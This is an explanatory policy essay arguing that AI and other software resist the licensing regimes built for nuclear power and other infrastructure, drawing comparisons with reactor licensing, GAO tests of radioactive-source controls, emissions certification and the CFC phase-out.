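# Why software-based technologies resist licensing regimes built for infrastructure industries

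## What a license is and what it needs to work

A license is permission from a public authority without which an activity is illegal. Governments license nuclear reactors, vaccines, aircraft, radio stations, doctors and pubs. Whether they should also license artificial intelligence has been debated since 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency to do it. In June 2026 the White House instead issued an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for sharing advanced models with federal evaluators. The order also forbade anyone to read it as authority for mandatory licensing, as Koonin (2026) notes in *Regulating AI Development*.

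Anyone who makes policy for a new technology has to ask whether a license can work and, if it can't, what else the state can do. A technology's danger is a reason to want a license, but whether the license would work depends on who makes the technology, where, from what, and at what cost.

### Licenses and the duties that resemble them

Licensing dates back to at least 1217, when a revision of Magna Carta required a license to transfer crown lands. In 1552, Parliament required one to keep an alehouse. *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of the airwaves, recounts this history and draws two points from it. A license bars anyone without one from lawfully starting the activity. It also imposes duties on the holder, as when Tudor alehouse keepers had to answer for their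 customers' behavior.

Licenses differ in how much review they require. A company that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and clinical studies, a description of how it makes the product and a draft label. The FDA reviews the application and may inspect the factory. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues treat this kind of review and deliberation as the distinguishing feature of licensing, and say that governments mostly use licensing to maintain a minimum standard or ration something scarce. A lighter form, the general license, gives standing permission to a whole class of small users who meet set conditions, with no individual review. The US Treasury's sanctions office issues both individual and general licenses, and considers an individual application only when no general license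 covers the transaction.

Four other duties look similar and do less.

- Registration is a duty to tell the authority who you are and what you do, without needing its consent. People who agree to act in the United States for a foreign government must register with the Department of Justice within ten days, and can go to prison if they willfully don't.
- Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets a standard and answers for it later if it does not. It can sign the declaration and start selling the same day.
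- A disclosure duty obliges a firm to publish information. The audience is the public, where registration informs only the government.
- Liability after harm involves no step in advance at all. Someone gets hurt, sues, and a court makes the responsible party pay, provided the victim can find that party and it has the money.

The name a statute gives a requirement is a poor guide to whether it works as a license. The test is whether an official can refuse permission before the activity begins. The US *Administrative Procedure Act* defines "license" broadly enough to include permits, certificates, approvals and even registrations. American pesticide makers "register" their products, but the Environmental Protection Agency first weighs each pesticide's costs and benefits and can refuse, so the registration is in effect a license.

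### The four needs

A license binds people only if the authority can identify the applicant, find the object or site, judge evidence before the activity starts, and impose a sanction that hurts.

A licensing office can easily deal with firms that apply, but to notice the ones that don't, it needs a rough list of everyone who could be carrying out the licensed activity. High capital costs more or less provide that list. A company that needs billions for a plant must go to banks, shareholders, contractors and landowners, so the regulator will know its name long before the plant opens.

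Physical bulk also makes the licensed object easier to find and monitor. Koonin, a senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that nuclear arms control has partly succeeded because enrichment plants and reactors are large, satellites and air samples can reveal them, and the uranium has to come through supply chains that governments can watch. Inspectors can therefore visit sites and count what is there. Even so, Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded inspectors for periods.

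A regulator can search more easily when there are few firms, but it can manage with many if what it licenses is conspicuous enough. The FCC oversees more than three million licenses. It can find unlicensed stations because a transmitter has to emit a signal, which direction-finding equipment in the commission's vehicles can trace to its source. The Brookings essay describes one pirate station that the FCC found and shut down in the attic of a Brooklyn tenement. Its operator was an ordinary person using a laptop and a cheap off-the-shelf transmitter. Alehouses were also cheap and numerous, but each had a door that customers could find, so a constable could find it too.

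The need people most often forget is evidence. Officials who must decide in advance need something to base the decision on, and some industries produce it at the earliest stage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives two American examples: a company needs a special certificate before it may test-fly a new aircraft, and a permit before it may build even a test reactor. Expensive plant also helps. Engineers draw up the design years ahead, so the regulator can read it early, and what they build stays much the same for decades, so the regulator's judgment remains useful. *AI Model Registries* (2024) adds that licensing suits mature industries in which people already understand how to reduce the risks.

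General-purpose AI is hard to evaluate for a license. Guha and colleagues contrast it with cars, whose crash tests work because they imitate real accidents. A model that can draft contracts, write code and discuss virology has no standard accident to imitate. Developers also update their models often, and each update raises the question of whether the old approval still covers the new version. Reviews can also be slow. The FDA's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, even after great improvement since the 1980s.

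A license also needs a sanction that license holders fear. Revoking a license ruins a firm that has sunk its money into a plant with no other use, and the firm knows this, so the regulator seldom has to do it. A person with a laptop and no assets has much less to lose. Officials must also be willing to impose the penalties the law provides. US law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database, with fines that can run to thousands of dollars a day. Guha and colleagues cite a sample in which almost 55 percent of trials broke the reporting rules, yet officials shied away from punishing anyone, even though the sponsors were identifiable, could pay fines, and worked in a heavily regulated industry.

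Infrastructure industries, such as power generation, pipelines, railways and telephone networks, depend on large, fixed, expensive plant that few firms can afford and none can hide. They meet all four needs, mostly by accident. But the features that make a license enforceable also make it a barrier that protects existing firms from new competitors. The former FCC chairman says that spectrum licensing came to protect the business of license holders more than the public, and he expects the same of AI licenses.

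### What software lacks

Most software fails to meet these needs because another copy costs almost nothing, it doesn't have to be made or run at a particular site, and it has a very large number of possible makers.

AI is a less simple case, and explaining why requires a few terms. An AI model is a program whose behavior comes from a very long list of numbers instead of rules written by a programmer. During training, computers run the model on huge amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjust those numbers to improve the results. The finished numbers, called the model's weights, are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy like any other. If the developer lets anyone download and run that file, the model is called open-weight. Compute is the computing work used to train or run a model, and engineers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A frontier developer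 is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day.

Some proposals would single out these companies with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Algorithmic progress, which means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, can undermine the threshold. So can distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one.

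Koonin argues that AI offers nothing an inspector could check. A model's weights can be sent across the world in seconds and run without any outward sign, and the methods are in the open literature. He writes that a model of 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) training on a rented cluster looks the same from outside as a weather forecast. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes a related point, rating AI below nuclear technology on "excludability", the extent to which anyone can restrict access to a resource.

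The weather-forecast example is weaker than it seems. The owner of a rented cluster knows at least who is paying for it. A model with 70 billion parameters is also below the frontier; Guha and colleagues put GPT-4, a model from 2023, in the trillions. They accept that such models take more compute than any one person can get, but they expect better methods to bring small models up to the level of large ones. If that happens, a licensing office that began with a handful of applicants would get many more. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, already held more than 120,000 models in October 2023, though only a small share would have interested a regulator.

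How well a license works depends heavily on when it applies. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex plant, with AI models, which spread easily once somebody releases the weights. Until then, the weights may sit on the servers of one company that a regulator can find and fine, but no authority can recall them after release. A license to release a model is therefore different from a license to train one, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal, considers both.

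### RAND's comparison of four technologies

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, published by the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2024) tried to place AI among older technologies by comparing nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering on four characteristics. A "dual use" technology has both civilian and military applications.

| Technology | Risk to security or safety | Dual use | Hard for new developers to enter | Physical assets that can be controlled |
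|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The genetic engineering row covers the period of the 1975 Asilomar Conference, where scientists agreed on terms for resuming experiments they had voluntarily halted. Vermeer warns that both the technology and the threat have changed since then.

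The last two columns matter most for licensing. Nuclear technology has a yes in both. Encryption has a no in both, and although it poses a real security risk, US export controls failed to keep strong products from determined users. Genetic engineering has no high barrier to entry, but the work involves cell cultures and human subjects, and laws on those give the authorities a way to control it.

These are one analyst's judgments, and the last column is softer than it looks. The Internet and encryption both run on computers, but Vermeer credits only the Internet with controllable assets, because he regards encryption as mainly knowledge, algorithms and software. AI could go either way on that reasoning. He gives it no row of its own and offers three scenarios instead:

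1. AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Elements of nuclear governance may then fit, perhaps with an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites.
2. AI poses minimal risks. Governments can then leave most of the work to private standards bodies, as they did with the Internet.
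3. AI poses substantial risks but has few barriers to entry. Vermeer warns against aggressive controls here, with encryption in mind, and prefers shared norms that trusted scientific bodies help to build, as in genetic engineering.

He says that whether we face the first scenario or the third depends on whether people can easily create dangerous models on general-purpose computers, without specialized hardware. If they can, control of physical assets may not be possible. The third scenario is worrying because norms fail too. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, against his own country's rules, and other researchers had known about his work and not stopped him.

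Vermeer treats the barrier to entry as a single quantity, so the list omits the case of a model that is extremely expensive to train but nearly free to copy. Such a model would fit the first scenario until its weights leaked and the third afterward.

### Choosing where to apply a rule

Ellen Goodman's *Regulatory Analogies, LLMs, and Generative AI*, an essay in *Critical AI*, examines four comparisons that people use to argue for different kinds of AI regulation. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, because of the potential for catastrophe; to consumer products, which pose a range of risks to users; to drugs, which undergo extensive review before release; and to pollution, which the law addresses with a variety of tools. Goodman concludes that AI law will have to draw on many precedents without following any one exclusively.

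That seems right, and the four needs help explain why, since each comparison is strongest on a different one. Nuclear weapons require material that inspectors can find, drugs come with trial evidence, polluters have outlets where someone can measure emissions, and consumer products have a company responsible for them. Lawmakers can also borrow part of a regime without adopting all of it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars are studying the nuclear industry's rules on accident liability and incident reporting, which could apply to AI firms even if none needed a license.

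If a license won't work, regulators can look for another control point, a place in a supply chain where a rule can be enforced because the firms or objects there are few and easy to find. The control point is often an intermediary, a business between maker and user, such as a shop, host, cloud service or payment firm. Sometimes the best control point is outside the technology. Guha and colleagues discuss the fear that AI will help people make biological weapons, and ask which will be more numerous, open models, laboratories able to produce pathogens, or suppliers of the raw materials. They suggest that if models will be, it may be better to place controls on the laboratories and suppliers. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, state the general rule that an intervention is likely to work better the more precisely lawmakers can identify the harm and the actor best placed to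 prevent it.

For any technology, then, the tests run in this order:

1. Does the activity depend on a physical object or material that an inspector can find? Nuclear power is the model case.
2. If not, does the harm come from a few sources that someone can measure, as with much pollution?
3. If not, is there at least a company that a regulator or court can hold to account, as with consumer products?
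4. What happened when governments tried to license or restrict similar technologies, in this case earlier software?
5. Can a small group build the thing cheaply, and is that getting easier?
6. Could officials write a license for the largest makers that defines who needs one, gives them something to judge and survives evasion?
7. Where a license fails or leaves gaps, which other control point is available: the chips, cloud services and data centers, the company itself, or distribution and use?

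## Looking for a physical object to control: nuclear power

A power reactor takes years to build, stays in one place for decades and runs on fuel that few factories can make. US law relies on each of these facts to enforce a license. The same law covers thousands of hospitals, factories and work crews that use small radioactive sources, and undercover investigators have repeatedly evaded its licensing controls on those sources.

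### What the law controls

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission and gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material and the plants that made it. Congress revised the act in 1954 to bring private companies into nuclear power, as Guerra and Khlaaf recount in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. From then on, the government controlled civilian reactors mainly by licensing them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in 1975.

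The 1954 act requires a license for certain facilities and materials. A reactor is a "utilization facility", and a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel is a "production facility". The act calls plutonium and enriched uranium "special nuclear material", and unenriched uranium and thorium "source material". "Byproduct material" is mostly radioactive material made in reactors, such as the cesium-137 in some medical devices. An inspector with the right instruments can identify a sample regardless of what its owner says it is for.

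### The steps of a reactor license

Under the older of the NRC's procedures, which dates from 1956, a company needs permission twice. It first applies for a construction permit, with a preliminary safety analysis of the design and the site. NRC engineers review the application, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of independent experts, gives its opinion, and opponents can ask for a hearing. This step is enforceable because a company can't secretly dig foundations, pour concrete and bring in a reactor vessel weighing hundreds of tons.

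When the design is final, the company applies for an operating license. The NRC can enforce this requirement by controlling access to fuel. A finished reactor cannot run without fuel, and the few factories that make it also need licenses and may ship it only to customers with permission to receive it. Since 1989, companies have also been able to apply for a combined license that covers construction and operation, but before anyone loads fuel, the NRC must still confirm that the plant matches what it approved.

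Once a plant is running, the NRC keeps resident inspectors there full time. They have offices on the site and can walk into the control room unannounced. The NRC can do this because plants don't move and there are few of them. In 2024 the United States had 94 operating power reactors at 54 plants, belonging to a few dozen companies at most, so two inspectors per plant came to little more than a hundred people.

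The NRC can also order a plant to shut down. It did so at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in March 1987, after it learned that control room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed shut for about two years. An owner can't secretly ignore such an order, because a large reactor sends around a gigawatt into a grid that other people run and meter, and they would notice the power.

### What one review takes

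The best-documented recent review is of NuScale Power's small modular reactor, which is small enough to be built mostly in a factory. NuScale wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to certify the design so that anyone who later applied to build the reactor could rely on the certificate.

NuScale applied for design certification on the last day of 2016. NRC staff finished their safety review in August 2020, within the 42 months they had planned, according to *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022). The commission then had to write the approval into its regulations. Its rule, *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), took effect in February 2023, more than six years after the application. NuScale said in 2020 that it had spent over $500 million and more than two million hours of labor compiling the information for its application,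 as Canary Media reports in *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*.

The NRC staff blame both sides for how much work the review took. NuScale applied before it had finished designing the piping or testing an important valve in the emergency cooling system, and the tests led to redesigns during the review. The staff kept a list of 29 "highly challenging issues". One was whether the emergency cooling system could move boron, which absorbs neutrons, in a way that restarted the chain reaction after a shutdown. The NRC wanted answers to its questions within 30 days. NuScale asked for 60, and met the longer deadline about 70 percent of the time. The staff also admit that they divided the work among specialists who didn't always know how much their part mattered to overall safety, and that they overran their own internal estimates.

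The NRC bills applicants by the hour. Six design certifications took between 108,000 and 257,104 staff hours each, averaging 179,395, according to the NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025). At the 2024 rate of $317 an hour, the average comes to about $57 million. That is roughly a ninth of what NuScale says it spent on its application, and a far smaller fraction of the cost of a large plant. The two newest reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion. An industry that makes few products, at billions of dollars each, can spend years proving that one of them is safe.

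### Why owners obey

The owner of a nuclear plant pays most of its costs before selling any electricity, so even a temporary shutdown is expensive. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs at 90 percent of capacity and sells its power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns about $860,000 a day. If the NRC shuts it down, that income stops, but the owner still owes loan payments and most of the wages. The construction money is already spent, so the owner will accept almost any repair that costs less than the plant's remaining earnings. Some of those earnings are decades away, because a first license runs for up to 40 years and the NRC can renew it.

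A company that hasn't started building is in a different position, because it can still walk away. Rules that an existing owner grumbles about and obeys may be enough to stop a new plant from ever being built. (Owners must also carry accident insurance under a federal scheme, the Price-Anderson Act.)

Sunk capital also gives the owner a reason to hide problems and can make the regulator reluctant to act. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio so that workers could look for cracks. The owner, FirstEnergy, argued for a delay, and the NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about FirstEnergy's finances had influenced the delay. FirstEnergy's nuclear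 subsidiary later paid $28 million to resolve a criminal case over false statements to the NRC. The NRC had inspectors stationed at the plant but still depended on what the owner told it.

### Counting the material

At the international level, the object to control is nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments with civilian nuclear programs aren't diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. This is closer to auditing than licensing. The IAEA doesn't issue licenses and can't refuse a country permission to build a reactor.

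The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards use a unit called the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a first bomb, allowing for losses during processing and manufacture.

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
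| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The agency also sets itself deadlines for noticing a loss. They are about a month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready to use, three months if the material is still inside spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

The accounting works as it would in a warehouse. An operator divides its plant into areas and records what enters and leaves each one. For any period,

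*material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock*

where the closing stock is what people actually find when they measure. Inspectors check the books, weigh containers, take samples and fit seals and cameras so that nobody can move material between visits.

Accounting for nuclear material is easy at a power reactor, because fuel comes in large numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. It is much harder at a plant that dissolves used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. If such a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 percent, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also have to rely on cameras and seals.

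Iraq and Libya evaded the International Atomic Energy Agency in different ways. Iraq let inspectors visit its declared sites while it worked on enrichment in places they didn't visit, some in the same complex. The scale of its program became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. Libya bought centrifuge parts from a Pakistani-run smuggling network and gave up its program in 2003, after Western governments had intercepted a shipment. The agency's accounts of nuclear material didn't reveal either program because neither country had declared the material involved.

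Inspections in North Korea detected cheating but did not stop the country from building a bomb. North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but in 1992 the IAEA's samples showed that it had done so several times. It refused further access, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it does not control any plant that it could close itself.

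After Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program came to light, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up an additional agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared work, partly by swabbing surfaces for traces of uranium. Inspectors still can't verify material they can't reach. After the Israeli and US strikes on Iran in June 2025, they could no longer verify a stock of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is more than ten significant quantities. Controlling AI chips the way fissile material is controlled would likely face the same difficulties, since counting objects works well only at declared sites.

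### Thousands of small users

Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat cancer, manufacturers to sterilize instruments, and construction crews to look for flaws in welds. Most of these users need a specific license, which an official grants after reading an application. There are roughly 18,000 of these licenses. The NRC has handed much of the work to 39 "agreement states", which run their own programs under compatible rules.

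Below that level, the NRC uses general licenses, which are standing permissions that need no individual review, for devices such as industrial gauges and exit signs that glow with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. These devices are hard to track, even for a large and law-abiding company. When Walmart checked its stores in 2008 and 2009, it found that it had lost about 15,800 of the signs, roughly a fifth of its stock.

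Regulators sort radioactive sources into five categories by how much harm they could do. A category 3 source holds at least enough material to cause permanent injury. Category 2 starts at ten times that amount, and category 1 at a thousand times. Regulators track category 1 and 2 sources individually, and a seller must verify the buyer's license with the authorities. For category 3, a seller could accept a copy of the license instead.

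The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested these controls undercover several times. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes one of these tests and summarizes the earlier ones.

| Published | What the investigators did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Carried radioactive material through US ports of entry with a fraudulent license | They got it into the country |
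| 2007 | Applied for a license for a company that existed only on paper, then altered the license | A genuine NRC license, and sellers' agreement to supply a dangerous quantity |
| 2016 | Applied for licenses for three fictitious companies | One license in three attempts, and orders with two sellers for double the permitted amount |
| 2022 | Sent forged licenses to two US sellers | Both sold and shipped category 3 material |

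In *Discussion of GAO Report on NRC's Materials Licensing Program*, Woodward (2017), a GAO official, explains that the 2007 license was for a category 4 quantity, which is unlikely to injure anyone permanently. The investigators altered the license so that it covered a dangerous quantity.

For the 2016 test, GAO leased vacant premises for each company, two in agreement states and one in a state where the NRC issues licenses itself. Each company applied for a source just below the category 2 threshold. When one application succeeded, the investigators altered the license and placed orders with two sellers that together added up to category 2. White, a physicist at the NRC, replied that GAO had succeeded "in only one case" (White 2016). Three attempts are too few to show how often the screening fails, but an attacker needs only one license and can keep applying.

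In the 2022 test, the investigators forged a license instead of applying for one. They paid the invoices and had the material shipped, then refused each delivery so that it went back to the seller. GAO points out that someone could buy from several sellers this way and build up a category 2 quantity without going through the category 2 checks. Any rule that takes effect at a set amount has this weakness if people can combine purchases that each fall below it.

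The investigators failed when they tried to buy from a foreign seller. The seller asked the state regulator about the license, and the state recognized the forgery and called the FBI. No US rule required the seller to check, and it lost a sale by doing so. GAO had recommended in 2016 that the NRC require all category 3 sellers to check licenses with the regulator. In 2022 the NRC was still working on a rule that it didn't expect to finish before the end of 2023, and it saw no reason for an emergency order in the meantime.

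The two agencies disagreed about how much harm a category 3 source could cause. The NRC counted only prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation, which such a source would be unlikely to cause. GAO also counted the effects of evacuation and cleanup, and expected hundreds of deaths from the evacuation and billions of dollars in damage. GAO's argument is stronger. In 2019, an accident at the University of Washington released about one curie of cesium-137, less than a category 3 quantity, and the cleanup and other costs came to $156 million.

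None of the tests involved a reactor, and it is hard to imagine one that could, because a sham company that can rent an empty office and print a license still can't fake a power plant. Reactor licenses and the kind of license tested come from the same law and, in many states, the same agency. They differ in the size, cost and number of the things they cover.

### Did licensing stifle nuclear power?

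*Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), President Trump's Executive Order 14300, makes the opposite complaint, that licensing controls reactors too tightly. It says the United States authorized 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of those authorized since have entered commercial operation. The order blames the commission for guarding against the most remote risks and says it profits from delay because it charges by the hour. It also criticizes the "linear no-threshold" model, which assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, does harm in proportion to its size.

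Some of this criticism is fair. The NRC staff's own report on NuScale found that most reviews since the 1990s had run late or taken a lot of staff time, and that the agency hadn't routinely estimated the hours beforehand. NuScale complained that, without an appeal process, the burden grew "from one applicant to the next". The staff declined to create one, saying applicants could already take a dispute to senior managers or the commissioners.

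But the two-reactor figure doesn't show that the NRC refused to license plants. By the time of the NuScale report, it had completed reviews for 14 new reactors under the combined license and approved all of them. Two are running, at Vogtle. The owners of two more, at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and nobody started building the other ten. Since those twelve had approval, the most likely obstacles were the cost of construction and the price of competing gas. The critics' best reply is that regulation is part of the construction cost, particularly when the NRC demands changes to a half-built plant. The order addresses this by telling the agency to set a high bar for such demands. How much of the cost comes from regulation is still in dispute, and the number of finished reactors can't settle it.

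The order gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its rules. It called for a smaller role for the advisory committee and a decision on any new reactor within 18 months of the application, backed by a cap on fees. By September 2026 the NRC had proposed nearly all of the new rules, which it was still finalizing that autumn. One change, described in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), lets hearings begin while the staff are still reviewing the application. The NRC expects most hearings to end in about a year, whereas they often used to take several.

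Part 53, the best-known reform, goes back further, to 2019, when Congress asked for it because the existing rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water. Designers of other kinds had to request one exemption after another. The NRC finished Part 53 in March 2026, more than a year early. It sets safety standards for any type of reactor and gives designers more freedom in how they meet them. Applicants can use it or the old procedures. An NRC official expects approvals in 18 months or less and thinks the cost of an application could fall by half or more, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026).

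The agency has gone further for microreactors, which are small enough to build in a factory and move by truck. Under the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, published in May 2026, one construction permit could cover many sites or a large area. A general license would let a company start building before it had a permit, if somebody had already built and operated the design. Occasional inspections would replace resident inspectors, and some reactors could run without an operator on site. The NRC is adapting its license to smaller, cheaper and more numerous reactors, and the result looks more like the regime for radioactive sources. Regulators would still have strong control through fuel, but they would lose some of the leverage that comes from each plant being a huge, immovable investment.

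Guerra and Khlaaf, both safety engineers, object to this speed. They argue that AI companies, which want between 5 and 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, are pushing regulators to drop established safety principles with no tested replacement. They also argue that the order makes the NRC less independent. They oppose using language models to draft licensing documents because they think the paperwork is meant to make engineers reason through why a plant is safe. A small mistake in such a document could also be catastrophic.

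The NuScale review gives their argument some support. The boron problem required more analysis and design work, and it came up during a long review by people who kept asking questions. But long reviews aren't valuable in themselves, and much of NuScale's delay came from an unfinished design. The NRC approved a second version of the company's reactor in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule and before any of the new rules existed.

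## Looking for a few measurable sources: pollution

Most pollution comes from ordinary activities such as driving, heating a home or growing corn, and no agency could license everyone who does them. Environmental regulators usually work back along the supply chain to a stage with few firms and make those firms responsible. They also need something to measure at that stage. The United States has controlled the pollution of millions of people this way, by regulating a few dozen or a few thousand companies. For farm runoff, it has neither a stage with few firms nor something to measure, and much of that pollution remains.

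### Car makers instead of drivers

Americans had about 247 million registered motor vehicles in 2007. A vehicle's maker largely decides how much pollution it emits per mile, so the Clean Air Act puts the main duty on makers. A company can't sell a new car in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has issued a "certificate of conformity", which covers a group of vehicles with similar designs and emissions and lasts for a year at most. *EPA vehicle and engine compliance* (Blubaugh, 2021), a presentation by an EPA official, describes the certificate as a yearly license to produce. The agency issues about 600 of them to 36 makers of cars and light trucks. Production is even more concentrated, with 14 makers accounting for more than 97 percent of it in model year 2024, according to EPA (2026).

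EPA's *Multi-Pollutant Emissions Standards for Model Years 2027 and Later* describes three stages of checks. Before production, the maker tests prototypes and sends EPA the results. Prototypes are often hand-built, so EPA can also test engines straight from the assembly line. Later, EPA and the makers test cars that customers have been driving for years, and if a group of cars fails, the maker has to recall it. These checks don't require many inspectors. From 2014 to 2017, EPA carried out only 91 field inspections across a variety of the vehicle and engine industries it regulates. EPA (2024) reports a 99 percent reduction in common tailpipe pollutants such as carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides.

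Emissions certification is only as reliable as the test it is based on. In September 2015 EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments. EPA could still get a remedy because it was dealing with one large company rather than half a million drivers, and Volkswagen's US settlements came to more than $20 billion.

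A rule that is easy to enforce can still be repealed when policy changes. In February 2026 the EPA eliminated its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, though it still certifies cars for other pollutants.

### Measuring sulfur in the smokestack

Coal-burning power plants release sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain. When Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990, it started with the worst sources, listing by name 263 generating units at 110 power plants. In 1985, those units produced 57 percent of the sulfur dioxide from electric utilities.

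Congress capped total emissions and gave the plants' owners tradable allowances, each permitting one ton of sulfur dioxide. An owner could install a scrubber, burn cleaner coal, run the plant less or buy allowances from somebody else, without needing EPA's approval for the method. Instruments in each smokestack measured emissions continuously. After the year ended, the owner had 30 days to buy any missing allowances and then had to surrender one for every ton emitted.

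The instruments worked well. EPA's *1996 Compliance Report* (1997) reports that the sulfur dioxide monitors had a median error of 3.3 percent against a reference method and that the typical monitor ran 99 percent of the time. All 445 units with obligations in 1996 complied, including extra units that companies had brought into the program early and units with obligations only for nitrogen oxides.

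That record is impressive, but complying was also cheap. The units emitted 5.4 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1996, 35 percent less than that year's allowances permitted, and their owners had saved millions more allowances from 1995. An allowance cost $68 in March 1996, while the penalty for emitting a ton without one was more than $2,000. Hardly any owners had a reason to cheat, so 100 percent compliance is better evidence that emissions were measured well than that the cap was demanding.

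By EPA's count, the program covered more than 3,500 sources at virtually all fossil-fuel power plants from 2000 on. It could expand that far because each new source was another large, fixed smokestack that could be fitted with the same instruments.

### Phasing out the chemicals that damage ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In the 1980s people used them in refrigerators, car air conditioners, computer manufacturing and fire extinguishers. In 1987 the United States and 23 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cut production and consumption.

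EPA could have regulated the users, industry by industry, but they included "many thousands" of small firms. It published two rules in the Federal Register (1987) on the same day. In a final rule requiring companies to report their figures, it put the number of US producers at seven. In a proposed rule on how to make the cuts, it estimated that there were probably no more than 15 to 20 producers and importers combined. The Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988) put the number of domestic producers at five.

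EPA gave the producers and importers tradable quotas based on what they had made or imported in 1986. The Federal Trade Commission's economists cite EPA's estimates of what each approach would cost companies to administer. Engineering controls for each facility would have cost $227 million in the initial phase and $122 million a year after that. Quotas, auctions or fees would have cost $1.0 million to $1.9 million to start, and between $1.0 million and $23.6 million a year, depending on the scheme. Engineering controls would have cost more than a hundred times as much at the start, mainly because they require a plan and test results from every site, whereas a company with a quota only has to report a quantity.

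The meter was simple bookkeeping:

*consumption = production + imports − exports*

EPA asked for production records and customs papers so that it could check a company's figures against documents that weren't written for EPA. A duty to register usually works badly on people who would rather stay hidden, but EPA gave companies a reason to come forward. Any company that didn't report its 1986 figures within 30 days risked a fine of up to $25,000 a day and could lose its claim to a valuable quota.

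The economists preferred auctioning the quotas to giving them away, because scarcity would raise the price of CFCs and free quotas would give existing producers a windfall. They also worried that producers might hoard quotas to keep prices high. Both are familiar complaints about licenses. When a regulator chooses to control a stage of production with few firms, those firms may have market power.

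US production of new halons ended at the start of 1994 and of CFCs at the start of 1996, apart from limited exemptions. Worldwide, about 99 percent of the production of ozone-depleting chemicals has stopped. This is partly because there were few producers, but their financial interests also mattered. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont, the dominant producer, helped shape the treaty because it expected to earn more from substitutes than from CFCs, which were becoming less profitable. Jehn (2026) contrasts this with climate change, noting that CFCs were one product among many for their makers, while a fossil fuel company has little else to sell. A handful of companies are easy to regulate if they have something else to sell, but they can also organize against a rule more easily than thousands of small firms can.

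CFCs also leave evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected, and they later traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China. Measuring the air let them detect undeclared production, which nuclear inspectors cannot easily do when they rely on a country's declarations of its material.

### Upstream and downstream

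*The Design of a Carbon Tax* (Metcalf and Weisbach, 2009) concludes that the United States could cover 80 percent of its greenhouse gas emissions by collecting a tax at fewer than 3,000 points, and close to 90 percent at a modest extra cost. This assumes that the government collects the tax as far upstream, or as early in the supply chain, as is practical.

Nearly all of the 80 percent comes from burning three fuels. The figures are for 2006 to 2008.

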